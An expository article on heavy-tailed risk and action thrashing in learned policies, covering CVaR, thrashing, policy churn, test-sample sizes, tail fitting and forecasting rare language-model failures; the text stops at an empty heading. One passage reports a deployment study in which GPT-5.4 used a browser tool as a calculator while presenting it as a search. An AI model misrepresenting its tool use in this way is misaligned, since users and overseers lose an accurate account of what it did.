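# Heavy-Tailed Risk and Action Thrashing in Learned Sequential Policies

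## Policies, costs, tails and thrashing defined

A learned sequential policy is a rule, fitted to data, that chooses a series of actions, such as how many servers to run, how hard to brake, or which command to issue next. Developers usually judge such a policy by its average score over many test runs. A policy with a good average can still incur very large losses in a small fraction of runs, which is called heavy-tailed risk. It can also switch back and forth between actions without making progress, which is called action thrashing. Both problems may begin when the policy enters a state it seldom met in training and picks a wrong or unstable action, and the system's response then enlarges the error. Few studies follow this whole sequence in a single system, and most of the evidence covers only one step.

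### A policy that adds and removes servers

Suppose a company has trained a policy to adjust the number of servers behind its web service once a minute. The *state* is the situation at that minute, including how many servers are running or still starting up, how many requests are waiting, and how much traffic arrived recently. The *observation* is the part of the state that the policy receives, which may leave out, for example, a disk that is about to fail. The possible *actions* are to add a server, remove one, or hold. A *policy* maps the current observation, or the history of observations, to an action or to a set of probabilities over actions.

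One complete run from start to finish is an *episode*, or rollout. If an episode lasts a day, it has 1,440 steps. Each minute t brings a cost c_t, say the rent of the running servers plus a penalty for every request in the queue, and the cost of the whole episode is

C = c_1 + c_2 + … + c_1440.

Researchers in reinforcement learning (training policies by trial, error and reward) more often measure rewards than costs, and they call an episode's total reward the *return*. If reward is cost with the sign reversed, an episode with a very high total cost falls in the right tail of the cost distribution and the left tail of the return distribution.

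The *visitation frequency* of a state, or of a group of similar states, is the share of time steps that the policy spends there. A year of training traffic contains 525,600 minutes. If the queue held more than 5,000 requests while half the servers were restarting for 26 of those minutes, that group of states has a visitation frequency of about 0.005 percent, and the policy had very little data from which to learn how to act there. The frequency in deployment may differ, both because traffic changes and because the policy helps to produce the states it encounters. Policy and environment form a *closed loop*, in which each acts on the other's output. For example, a policy that removes servers a little too early creates backlogs that were rare in the training data. A description of a state as "rarely visited" should therefore specify whether this means in training, in deployment, or both.

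The *operational risk* of such a policy is the risk of loss from running it, for example through outages, dropped requests or rent for idle machines. The term comes from banking. According to *OpRisk in Perspective*, it came into use after a rogue trader ruined Barings in 1995. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision now applies it, in *Calculation of RWA for operational risk*, to losses from failures of a bank's processes, people or systems and from outside events.

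### Heavy tails, the tail index and CVaR

The tail of a cost distribution is the probability P(C > x) that an episode costs more than x, for large x. To speak of a heavy tail one needs something to compare it with. Nair, Wierman and Zwart, in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, note that a Gaussian distribution has a heavier tail than a uniform one, and an exponential distribution a heavier tail than a Gaussian, though none of these counts as heavy-tailed. The exponential is the yardstick. A random variable X is *heavy-tailed* if, for every rate μ > 0,

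lim sup P(X > x) / e^(−μx) = ∞ as x → ∞.

So however slow an exponential decay is, the tail of X exceeds it by arbitrarily large factors at some arbitrarily large values of x. Nair and his co-authors prove that this holds exactly when the expected value of e^(sX) is infinite for every s > 0, which is often easier to check.

The best-known heavy tail is the power law, and its standard example is the Pareto distribution, with

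P(X ≥ x) = (x / x_m)^(−α) for x ≥ x_m,

where x_m is the smallest possible value and α is the *tail index*. A smaller α means a heavier tail. With α = 2, a loss ten times as large is a hundred times rarer; with α = 1 it is only ten times rarer. The variance is infinite once α is 2 or less, and the mean is infinite once α is 1 or less. Compare a Pareto variable with x_m = 1 and α = 2 to an exponential variable with mean 1. Values above 10 have a probability of 1 in 100 under the Pareto and about 1 in 22,000 under the exponential. Above 20 the figures are 1 in 400 and roughly 1 in 500 million. On an ordinary chart the two curves look much alike, and the difference only becomes plain on a logarithmic scale.

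Definitions of the tail index vary. *Data-Driven Sequential Sampling for Tail Risk Mitigation* (Ahn and Kim, 2025) defines it as β = 1/α, so a larger index there means a heavier tail. Some heavy-tailed distributions, such as the lognormal, are not power laws, so no finite α describes them.

The tail index gives the shape of the far tail, but an operator usually wants a figure in units of cost. *Value at risk* (VaR) supplies a threshold. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) define it as the lowest amount that the loss will not exceed with a chosen probability, for instance 99 percent. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) averages the outcomes in the remaining worst fraction p. In symbols,

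VaR_p is the smallest x with P(C > x) ≤ p, and CVaR_p is (1/p) times the integral of VaR_u over u from 0 to p.

In finance, CVaR is also called expected shortfall, mean excess loss and tail VaR. For the exponential variable with mean 1, the VaR at p = 1 percent is 4.6 and the CVaR is 5.6, so the threshold gives a fair idea of what lies beyond it. For the Pareto variable with α = 2, the two figures are 10 and 20. With α = 1.2 they are 46 and 279, so the threshold alone is a poor guide to the losses beyond it.

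Ahn and Kim prove that, for losses with power-law-like tails, ranking alternatives by tail probability, VaR or CVaR gives the same winner as ranking them by tail index, provided the comparison is made far enough into the tail. At less extreme levels the rankings can disagree, so which policy is riskier depends on how rare an event the operator cares about. For example, one policy's cost might follow a Pareto law with α = 3 and x_m = 10, and another's a Pareto law with α = 2 and x_m = 1. The second has the heavier tail, but its VaR at 1 percent is 10, against 46 for the first, and its VaR exceeds the first's only at tail probabilities below one in a million.

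### Three different things that people call heavy-tailed

Nair and his co-authors remark that five people from different fields are likely to give five definitions of "heavy-tailed". Researchers working on learned policies apply the term to three situations in particular, each of which needs a different description.

One kind of heavy tail is a true power law, where the probability of a cost above x falls roughly as x^(−α) with no upper cutoff. The server example may have such a tail if the queue has no limit and the penalty grows with its length. The worst day so far is then a weak guide to the worst day to come, which may have several times the cost.

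Bad outcomes can also form a rare second cluster. Suppose 995 days in 1,000 cost about 100 each, and on each of the other 5 the policy shuts down servers during a traffic surge and the day costs 10,000. A histogram of these costs has two humps and nothing beyond the second, so a tail index fitted to them would not describe anything real. The operator needs to know how probable the second hump is and where it lies.

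CVaR still works for the two-cluster case, but its definition must be chosen carefully. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, observed that most definitions in use agree when losses vary continuously but can disagree when the distribution has jumps. In the server example, the VaR at 1 percent is 100, since only 0.5 percent of days cost more. The average cost is 10,000 over days costing *more* than the VaR, but about 150 over days costing *at least* the VaR. The definition by integral averages exactly the worst 1 percent of days, half of them bad and half ordinary, and gives 5,050. The cost distribution of any finite batch of test episodes also has jumps. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* works out the properties of CVaR for such distributions, which it calls particularly important in applications because of models built on scenarios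 and finite samples.

The remaining case is a bounded return with a long left tail. Suppose the service earns between 0 and 1 point each minute, so the day's return lies between 0 and 1,440. Most days might score above 1,400 while a few score 200. To study the left tail, one reverses the sign of the return and looks at the right tail, but the reversed return is still bounded above. If X never exceeds some bound B, then e^(sX) never exceeds e^(sB), so its expected value is finite and X cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. The same is true of the total cost of any episode with a fixed number of steps and a bounded cost per step, as in many simulated benchmarks.

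A bounded loss is not heavy-tailed in the strict sense, but that is little reassurance if it follows a power law over the whole range that anyone will observe. For example, a power-law loss with x_m = 1 and α = 1/2 has a mean of 199 if the simulator ends the episode when the loss reaches 10,000. With a cap of 1,000,000, the same policy has a mean loss of 1,999, so the mean mostly reflects where the tester set the cap. To be useful, a claim that a bounded loss shows heavy-tailed behaviour must specify the range over which the power law holds and what ends it.

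According to Nair and his co-authors, researchers in several sciences have repeatedly announced heavy tails based on intuitive but flawed statistics. More careful analyses later upheld some of these findings and overturned others, including claims about the structure of the internet and the power grid. Work on automated systems often takes the premise of heavy tails from earlier literature. Ahn and Kim, for instance, treat it as widely recognised that safety-critical events in self-driving and similar systems are heavy-tailed, citing other work rather than measuring this themselves. How many test runs it takes to tell the cases apart is a separate statistical problem.

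### Thrashing, from memory pages to actions

The word "thrashing" comes from 1960s computing. Computers then had a small, fast main memory and a large, slow drum or disk, and they moved information between the two in blocks called pages. Several programs shared the main memory, and a program that needed a page not held there had to wait for the transfer. Denning (1968) used the word in *Thrashing* for the overhead and severe loss of performance that too many of these transfers cause. In a later history, *Virtual Memory*, Denning recalls that operators first saw thrashing as a sudden, unexpected drop in throughput when the number of programs passed a threshold that nobody knew how to calculate.

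His explanation is short. Let m be the probability that a reference to memory hits a missing page, and let T be the time to fetch a page, measured in memory references. The share of its time that a program spends computing is

e = 1 / (1 + mT).

For a fast drum, T was about 10,000. A program then computes half the time if it misses once in 10,000 references, but only 9 percent of the time if it misses once in 1,000. Denning then imagined adding one more program to n identical programs that just fill the memory. Each program now keeps displacing pages that the others are about to use, and the miss rate m rises by about 1/(n + 1). With n = 10 and an initial miss rate of one in 10,000, his formula implies that the average number of busy processors falls from 5 to about 0.01 when the eleventh program is added. Denning cautioned that arguments from averages only approximate a real machine's behavior,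 but the collapse he derived matches the sudden drop that operators had seen.

*Action thrashing* extends the idea to decisions. It is repeated switching or cycling between actions that uses up time or resources without progress. For example, suppose a server takes five minutes to start, and traffic is steady but slightly too heavy for the servers already running. The policy adds a server, removes it three minutes later, before it has handled any requests, and then adds another. The company pays for repeated start-ups without shortening the queue. Start-up corresponds to the page transfer, and serving requests corresponds to computation. This is an analogy, since Denning wrote only about paging. His threshold and sudden collapse follow from the arithmetic of shared memory, so they would have to be shown separately in any other system.

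The *switch rate* is the share of time steps at which the policy's action differs from the previous one. It cannot identify thrashing by itself. If scheduled jobs hit the service at the start of every hour, a good policy adds servers just beforehand and removes them afterwards, 24 times a day, and the benefit of each round justifies its cost. A policy that adds a server every minute for an hour and then removes one every minute for the next hour switches only once an hour, but under flat traffic all of that movement is waste. Lecture slides from Stanford University describe thrashing in memory as a "poor ratio of fetch to work", and the same test separates thrashing among actions from purposeful switching by comparing the cost of switching with its benefit. In practice, this means asking whether the same day, with the same traffic, would have gone better with fewer reversals.

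### Policy churn is a different phenomenon

Action thrashing happens within an episode while the policy itself stays fixed. A similar-sounding effect occurs during training. Many learned policies rest on a value function q(s, a), an estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. The *greedy* policy picks the action with the highest estimate, and the *action gap* is the distance between the best estimate and the second best. Each training update changes the estimates and may put a different action on top. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), measured how often this happens. For two successive policies π and π′ they computed, in each state,

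W(π, π′ | s) = ½ × the sum over actions a of |π(a | s) − π′(a | s)|,

which for greedy policies is 1 if the preferred action has changed and 0 if it has not. They then averaged W over states from the agent's recent experience.

In a typical run of DQN, a standard algorithm that trains a neural network to play Atari games, a single update changed the greedy action in about 10 percent of states. Schaul and colleagues had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a change of that size would take, and the median guess was 1,000. Late in training on Pong, when the score had stopped changing, each update still changed the greedy action in about 5 percent of states. Much of this churn is harmless, because in many states several actions lead to the same result, as when a game character is already falling. Some of it helps, because a changing policy tries more actions. When the team removed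 both churn and deliberate random actions from the agent's behaviour in training, performance collapsed in most games.

Churn compares two policies in one state, whereas the switch rate compares the actions of one policy at successive moments. A server policy frozen on Monday morning has zero churn from then on, but it may still add and remove servers all day. A policy still in training can change its preferred action in many states from one update to the next while behaving steadily within each day. In the training literature, "policy oscillation" or "chattering" means a cycle among value functions across updates, which is also distinct from switching under a fixed policy. If a system keeps learning while in service, an update in the middle of an episode can reverse an action, so measuring thrashing separately from the effects of updates requires keeping the policy's parameters fixed.

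The churn figures also largely omit rarely visited states, because they are averaged over states in the agent's recent experience. A variant of the algorithm that widens the action gap reduced churn substantially, which fits the idea that a choice between nearly tied actions is easy to change. This may also apply to a fixed policy, because its observations still change even though its parameters don't, and a small change in observation may be enough to switch the chosen action.

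## How an average hides rare large losses, and how many test runs reveal them

Suppose a company must choose between two policies. Policy A costs 10 in every episode. Policy B costs 9 in 99.9 percent of episodes and 1,009 in the other 0.1 percent. B's mean cost is 0.999 × 9 + 0.001 × 1,009 = 10, so the two policies have the same mean but very different tails. A's worst 1 percent of episodes still cost 10 each. In B's worst 1 percent, a tenth of the episodes cost 1,009 and the rest cost 9, so B's CVaR at that level is 0.1 × 1,009 + 0.9 × 9 = 109.

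Without knowing any of this, the company runs 500 test episodes of each policy. With probability 0.999^500, or about 0.61, B has no bad episodes. Its average is then 9, and it looks 10 percent cheaper than A. All 500 costs are also identical, so the sample standard deviation is zero and the usual confidence interval around the mean contains only the value 9. With probability 0.30, B has exactly one bad episode. Its average is then 11, and it looks 10 percent more expensive than A. Each further bad episode adds another 2 to the average, so no batch of 500 can produce the true mean of 10.

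The company needs to run about 3,000 episodes for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one bad episode. Estimating B's mean cost with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 100,000 episodes, because the standard deviation of the cost is 31.6.

### When the average itself settles slowly

Policy B's cost has a finite variance, so the error of its sample mean shrinks like n^(−1/2), where n is the number of episodes. Under a power law, the error may shrink more slowly. If α = 1.5 and the smallest possible cost is 1, the mean is 3, and the worst fraction p of episodes accounts for a share p^(1 − 1/α) = p^(1/3) of the total cost. The worst 1 percent of episodes account for about 22 percent of the total, and the worst 0.1 percent account for 10 percent.

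This cost has infinite variance, and the error of its sample mean over n episodes shrinks only like n^(−1/3). The exponent comes, roughly, from the largest cost. A cost exceeds x with probability x^(−1.5), so about one cost in n exceeds n^(2/3), and that one cost shifts the average by about n^(2/3)/n = n^(−1/3). Making the error ten times smaller therefore takes 1,000 times as many episodes, compared with 100 times as many when the variance is finite.

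For large n, the sample mean also falls below the true mean in about two batches out of three, which makes the system look safer than it is. A batch of 1,000 episodes has a 37 percent chance of containing no cost above 100, although such costs contribute a tenth of the mean. The sample standard deviation tends to keep growing as episodes are added, and it does not estimate any fixed quantity. Losses like these can arise when a system repeatedly multiplies a small error by a random factor, but the sampling problem is the same whatever the cause.

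### Equal averages and unequal tails in trained policies

Policies A and B are invented, but Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, found something similar in simulated walking robots. They trained policies with TD3, SAC and PPO, three popular algorithms for continuous control, where each action is a set of quantities such as joint torques rather than a choice from a list. For each algorithm, they did 20 training runs with different random seeds and saved ten checkpoints per run, for a total of 600 policies.

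They then updated each policy 1,000 times, each time taking a single training step from the same starting parameters with a different random batch of experience. They ran each updated policy for 1,000 time steps and recorded its return. The simulator and the policies were deterministic, and each run began in the same state, so any difference in return came from that one update.

To describe the bad outcomes, Rahn and colleagues defined a *left-tail probability*. If Y is the return after a random update, it is

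LTP = P(0 ≤ Y < ½ × mode(Y)),

where the mode is the most common return, which they read off a histogram with 100 bins. If most updated versions of a policy score about 4,000, the LTP is the share that score below 2,000. They measured from the mode because the mean of a lopsided distribution may not match what the policy usually does.

Policies with similar mean returns had very different standard deviations and left-tail probabilities. For some policies, up to roughly 10 percent of single updates led to an unexpectedly poor return. Two SAC policies for a hopping robot had about the same return. One hopped with a curved gait that was sometimes faster but unstable, and its returns had a thick left tail. The other hopped upright, sometimes more slowly, and its returns stayed close to their mean.

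To see how the poor returns came about, the team picked ten TD3 policies for each task with a left-tail probability above zero. From the updated versions of each policy, they took one successful run, with a return within 10 percent of the mean, and one failing run, with a return below half the mode. In nearly every pair, the two versions collected reward at almost exactly the same rate until the failing one made a sudden misstep, so the low returns came from these missteps and not from a general loss of skill. The two-legged walker fell, which ended the episode. The "half-cheetah", whose episodes do not end early, got stuck in positions that earned little or no reward, though it sometimes recovered.

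Rahn and colleagues also trained new policies to imitate the old ones. In the walker task, the copies' mean returns correlated with the originals' at 0.97, but their left-tail probabilities correlated at only 0.22. In the half-cheetah task, both correlations were above 0.97. Matching a policy's average behaviour may therefore reproduce its tail in one task but not in another. The team could reduce the left tail by rejecting any update that lowered the CVaR of the post-update returns too far. They used CVaR because left-tail probability is also low for a policy that always scores badly.

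Rahn and colleagues perturbed the policy's parameters, whereas an operator who freezes a policy keeps the parameters fixed while the states vary. An appendix repeats the measurement from other starting states for three TD3 runs and finds similar tails, but the variation still comes from the update. The experiments support the claim that a small change to a policy can cause a sudden large loss, but they do not show how often a frozen policy fails. They also involve no power-law fit, since "tail" here means any return below half the mode.

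### Measures of reliability and what they leave out

In an earlier paper, *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) separated three kinds of variation in returns: over time within one training run, between training runs, and between episodes of a fixed policy. For each kind, they measured dispersion (how wide the distribution is) by the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, and risk (how heavy its lower tail is) by CVaR. During training, they applied CVaR to the change in score from one evaluation to the next and to the *drawdown*, the drop from the best score so far.

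CVaR across episodes of a fixed policy is the measure closest to what an operator needs. Chan and colleagues applied it to five algorithms on simulated robot tasks, training each algorithm 30 times per task and testing each final policy for 30 episodes. SAC and TD3 had the best median performance during training but did relatively poorly on both fixed-policy measures, so a good typical score does not guarantee a reliable policy. Thirty episodes per policy reveal little about rare failures, since a failure that occurs once in 100 episodes is absent from 74 percent of batches of 30.

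Chan and colleagues define CVaR as the average of all returns at or below a chosen quantile. As in the server example, this average can include far too many ordinary episodes. For policy B, it includes every episode and gives a cost of 10, the same as for policy A, instead of 109.

Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023), in *Beyond Expected Return*, proposed a measure of what they call policy reproducibility, the ability of a policy to perform similarly each time it runs. They imagine a robot that cooks a superb breakfast on 85 percent of mornings and burns the eggs on the rest, which is about one morning a week. A second robot cooks a slightly plainer breakfast every day and has the same expected return. Most people would probably prefer the second robot. To capture the difference, Flageat and colleagues use the *median absolute deviation* (MAD),

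MAD = median of |R_i − median(R)|,

where R_1, R_2, … are the returns of the test episodes. They combine it with the mean in a lower confidence bound, LCB = mean − α × MAD, where the user chooses α (here a weight, not a tail index) according to how much a steady result is worth.

They ran each trained policy 256 times in two simulated robot tasks, with noise in the actions, the observations, the rewards, the starting state or the policy's parameters. In the four-legged "ant" task, noise in the actions gave a MAD of 119 for SAC and 108 for TD3. The MAD was below 1 for policies from an evolution strategy, a method that varies the parameters at random and moves toward versions that score well. With noise in the starting state, SAC's MAD was only 1.7, so the spread depends on both the algorithm and where the noise is added.

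MAD describes the ordinary spread of returns, not the tail. Flageat and colleagues chose it because outliers barely affect it when there are few episodes, but this also makes it insensitive to rare large losses. In their breakfast robot example, if the good breakfasts all score the same, more than half of the deviations from the median are zero, so MAD is zero despite the burnt breakfasts. The interquartile range, which they mention as an alternative, is also zero because less than a quarter of the breakfasts are burnt.

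Later practice in comparing algorithms gives the tail even less weight. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues showed in 2021 that comparisons based on five training runs per task on a set of Atari games gave false positives more than half the time. They recommended the *interquartile mean*, which drops the top and bottom 25 percent of runs and averages the rest. This is reasonable for judging which algorithm usually trains better, but it excludes the worst runs. Flageat and colleagues, for instance, report the interquartile mean of the MAD over ten training runs, so a run that produced an unusually erratic policy has little influence on the published figure.

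The table gives the exact values of these measures for the two policies from the start of this section, with no sampling error.

| Measure of cost | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 10 |
| Median | 10 | 9 |
| Interquartile mean | 10 | 9 |
| Interquartile range | 0 | 0 |
| Median absolute deviation | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 31.6 |
| CVaR, worst 1 percent | 10 | 109 |

### What a given number of test runs can establish

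A tester has to estimate these values from a limited number of episodes. If a failure has probability p and the episodes are independent, n episodes contain np failures on average. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to explain why direct testing loses resolution as outcomes become more severe.

Often the number of failures is zero. The chance of that is (1 − p)^n. Setting it equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the largest failure rate that remains plausible at the 95 percent level:

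p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 500 clean episodes, the upper bound is 0.6 percent, six times policy B's actual failure rate. Lowering the bound to 0.1 percent takes 3,000 clean episodes. With one failure in n episodes, the bound is about 4.7/n, and with two it is about 6.3/n.

The rule assumes independent episodes under the same conditions as deployment. If a company tests its server policy on 500 simulated days but builds them all from 20 recorded days of traffic, the test may provide little more evidence than 20 independent episodes would. The rule also limits only how often failures happen, not how large the losses are. A failure rate of 0.6 percent raises the mean loss by 6 if each failure adds a loss of 1,000, and by 6,000 if each adds a loss of a million.

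Similar reasoning gives a confidence interval for a quantile of any continuous distribution. Let K be the number of test episodes with losses above the true 99th percentile. Each episode has a 1 percent chance of exceeding it, so in 1,000 episodes K is between 4 and 16 with probability 0.96. The interval from the 17th-highest to the 4th-highest observed loss therefore contains the true 99th percentile with 96 percent confidence. The highest observed loss is a 95 percent upper confidence bound for the 99th percentile only if there are at least 299 episodes, and for the 99.9th percentile only if there are at least 2,995.

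CVaR is harder, because it depends on how large the extreme costs are as well as on how common they are. Ahn and Kim give the standard estimator. For the worst fraction p it is the smallest value, over all x, of

x + (1/(pn)) × the sum over episodes of max(C_i − x, 0).

When pn is a whole number, this equals the average of the pn highest costs. For the worst 1 percent of 1,000 episodes, a tester averages the ten highest costs. For policy B, the estimate is 9 with probability 0.37, the correct 109 with probability 0.37, and 209 or more the rest of the time.

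For large samples there is an approximate formula for the variance of this estimate:

[V + (1 − p)(CVaR_p − VaR_p)²] / (np),

where V is the variance of the costs beyond VaR_p. With 1,000 episodes and p = 1 percent, the standard error is about 8 percent of the true CVaR for an exponential cost and 21 percent for a Pareto cost with α = 3. For α of 2 or less, V is infinite and the formula no longer applies.

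Many testers use the bootstrap instead. They draw new batches at random, with replacement, from the observed episodes and recompute the CVaR for each batch. If policy B's batch contains no failure, every new batch gives 9, and the interval again has zero width. In general, no method can put an upper limit on CVaR from the observed costs alone, because up to 3/n of episodes may be of a kind the test missed, and these could have any cost. A limit is possible if the maximum cost is known. For example, if no episode can cost more than 1,009, then observing 1,000 episodes that each cost 9 limits the CVaR over the worst 1 percent to about 0.3 × 1,009 + 0.7 × 9 = 309.

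### Fitting a curve to the tail

A tester who wants the probability of a cost higher than any in the sample has to extrapolate. The usual tool comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and rare exceedances. For a wide class of distributions, the amount by which a cost exceeds a high threshold u approximately follows a *generalized Pareto distribution*:

P(C > u + y | C > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ).

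The scale β sets the typical size of the excess, and the shape ξ determines how slowly the tail falls. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with α = 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential, and if ξ is negative, the loss has a maximum.

Suppose 1 percent of runs cost more than 100, and a fit to those runs gives ξ = 0.5 and β = 20. A cost above 500 exceeds the threshold by at least 400, so

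P(C > 500) ≈ 0.01 × (1 + 0.5 × 400/20)^(−2) = 0.01 × 11^(−2),

which is about 8 in 100,000. The same fit puts the mean excess over the threshold at β/(1 − ξ) = 40, so the CVaR over the worst 1 percent is 140.

Such a figure is imprecise. In a test of 10,000 runs, 100 would exceed the threshold, and the standard error of ξ would be roughly (1 + ξ)/√100 = 0.15, so values of ξ from 0.2 to 0.8 are plausible. With β held at 20, the probability ranges from 0.3 to 29 in 100,000 across those values. A full fit gives a somewhat narrower range, because higher estimates of ξ tend to come with lower estimates of β. The choice of threshold adds uncertainty, because a low threshold includes ordinary runs that do not follow the formula and a high one leaves few runs to fit. Testers therefore repeat the fit at several thresholds and check that ξ stays roughly constant.

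Comparing policies can be easier than estimating the risk of each one. Ahn and Kim point out that the standard estimators of tail probability, VaR, and CVaR become unreliable far into the tail, where a batch contains few or no losses. They propose estimating each alternative's tail index and choosing the alternative with the lightest tail. They prove that this leads to fewer wrong choices than comparing the standard estimates when the events are rare enough relative to the number of samples. For less extreme events, the standard estimates may do better. The method assumes that every alternative has a power-law-like tail, and policy B does not have one.

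No fit of this kind can reveal a failure mode that is absent from the sample. Suppose policy B's ordinary costs vary between 8 and 10, and its 500 test episodes contain no failure. A generalized Pareto fit to the highest of these costs may describe them very well, but it will put the probability of a cost above 1,000 at practically zero. A policy B′ that behaves exactly like B in ordinary episodes but never fails could produce the same data, and any method that uses only the costs would then give the same answer for both policies. A batch without failures has probability 0.61 under B and 1 under B′, so it is only 1.6 times as likely under B′. The generalized Pareto formula extends the pattern of observed costs above the threshold, so it applies to the far tail only if whatever causes the largest losses also affects the smaller ones that the tester has observed.

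Testers have to get the missing information elsewhere, such as from knowledge of how the system can break or a search for the conditions that break it. Importance sampling helps if they can make failures more frequent in a known way. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used it to estimate probabilities of harmful output near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Testers can also record how close each run came to failing, not just whether it failed.

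### From a test set to deployment

A failure rate too low to show up in testing can still cause many failures in deployment. If a company tests its server policy for 3,000 simulated days without a failure, the rule of three still allows a daily failure rate of up to 0.1 percent. At that rate, a company running 1,000 separate services for a year would expect 365 days with a failure, counted across all services.

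Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to forecast failures across such a difference in scale. They studied single answers to queries, not long sequences of actions, but the statistical problem is the same. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so each query has an *elicitation probability*, the probability that an answer shows some unwanted behaviour. A query with an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000 can produce no bad answer in a test, so measuring this probability can reveal a risk that counting failures would miss.

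The method extrapolates from the highest elicitation probabilities in the test set. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that a fraction 1/n of queries exceed, which roughly predicts the highest one among n queries. Jones and colleagues turn each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and assume that for large n the score of Q(n) rises in a straight line with log n. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. Equivalently, −log Q(n) falls as a power of n. For example, if Q(100) is 0.001 and Q(1,000) is 0.01, then −log Q falls from 6.9 to 4.6, two-thirds of its value, when n grows tenfold. Two more tenfold increases in n bring it down to 2.05, so the highest elicitation probability forecast for 100,000 queries is about 13 percent.

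Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. They based their forecasts on the top ten test queries and, for comparison, also fitted a log-normal curve to all the test queries. The top-ten forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. They gave false reassurance by being too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the log-normal forecasts.

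The difference was greater for forecasts of how many queries would exceed an elicitation probability that hardly any test query had reached. With 1,000 test queries, the typical error was about a factor of 6 for the top-ten method and about 11,000 for the log-normal. The log-normal forecasts got worse as the test set grew from 100 to 1,000 queries. A curve fitted to all the data mostly describes typical queries, and a small error in the extreme quantiles became a huge error in the predicted frequency.

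Many small risks can also add up, even when no single query is dangerous. If query i has elicitation probability p_i, the probability of at least one bad answer to n queries is 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n). For 100,000 queries that each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, this is 63 percent.

Jones and colleagues assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries, and their forecasts cover a scale-up of at most a factor of 1,000. The ten highest scores also depend heavily on which queries happen to be in the test set. Unlike a simple count, the method can predict failures that did not appear in any test answer, but it cannot predict failures from a type of query that the test set lacks.

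Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI checked predictions of this sort against real deployments in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed the last answer and had a new model write a replacement. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new answers, then counted them again in real traffic after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments. The predicted rates were off by a median factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

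OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, and notes that a million samples would probably miss a failure that happens once in ten million conversations. The chance of seeing such a failure even once would be about 10 percent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers harmful outputs whose probabilities may be as low as one in a billion, far too rare for ordinary sampling to detect reliably.

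Zero counts also make forecasts hard to score, because the ratio of a predicted rate to an actual rate is not meaningful if either is zero. When calculating ratios, Williams and colleagues therefore estimated the rate of K cases in N conversations as (K + ½)/(N + 1). With no cases in 100,000 conversations, this gives a rate of about 1 in 200,000. By the rule of three, the true rate could be six times as high, so this estimate is not an upper bound.

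However, the largest error came mainly from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which a larger sample would not have corrected. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would show "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search, 1.7 times per 100,000 conversations. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They compared GPT-5.4's real answers with its answers in the simulation and found that most of the largest errors came from differences between the environments, such as how tools responded. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

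## Why learned policies err in rarely visited states

A policy's errors tend to be largest in states that its training data barely covers. Training and testing both average over time steps, so rarely visited states have little effect on either. In an unfamiliar state, a neural network's output depends on what it learned from other states. As a policy gets better at its task, it also collects less data about how to recover from bad states.

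### Errors count in proportion to visits

Let d(s) be the visitation frequency of state s, and let ℓ(s) be how much worse the policy's action there is than the best action. The average loss is

L = the sum over states s of d(s) × ℓ(s).

An error of size 1 in states that make up 10 percent of time steps adds 0.1 to L. In states that make up 1 step in 100,000, an error must reach 10,000 to add the same amount. This weighting matters because limited data, time and network size prevent training from bringing every ℓ(s) to zero, so training reduces errors in common states at the expense of rare ones.

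Rare states also supply little data. A region that accounts for 1 in 100,000 steps supplies about ten samples, on average, in a million steps of training. With batches of 256 steps, only about one update in 390 includes any of them. The samples may not be independent. If each visit to the region lasts ten steps, ten samples probably come from a single visit, and a training run of this length has a 37 percent chance of never visiting the region.

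Testing by average return applies the same weights. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a standard identity that makes this exact. For two policies π and π′,

J(π′) − J(π) = (1 / (1 − γ)) × the average of A(s, a) over the states and actions that π′ visits.

Here J is the expected return when each later step counts γ times as much as the one before. The *advantage* A(s, a) is the change in return from taking action a once in state s and then following π, instead of following π throughout. If π is the best possible policy, no advantage is positive, and the identity expresses the shortfall of π′ as the sum of its errors, each weighted by how often π′ makes it. Each error includes all its later consequences, but even a disastrous one adds to the shortfall only in proportion to its frequency.

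Some safeguards use the same average. Many algorithms limit how much one update may change the policy, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the old and new action probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Gao and colleagues, like others, apply the limit to the average divergence over the states that the old policy visited. With a limit of 0.01, the divergence in a region that holds 1 step in 100,000 could reach 1,000 before that region alone exceeded the limit, so an update can completely replace the policy's behaviour there.

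### Extrapolation, and the data that improvement removes

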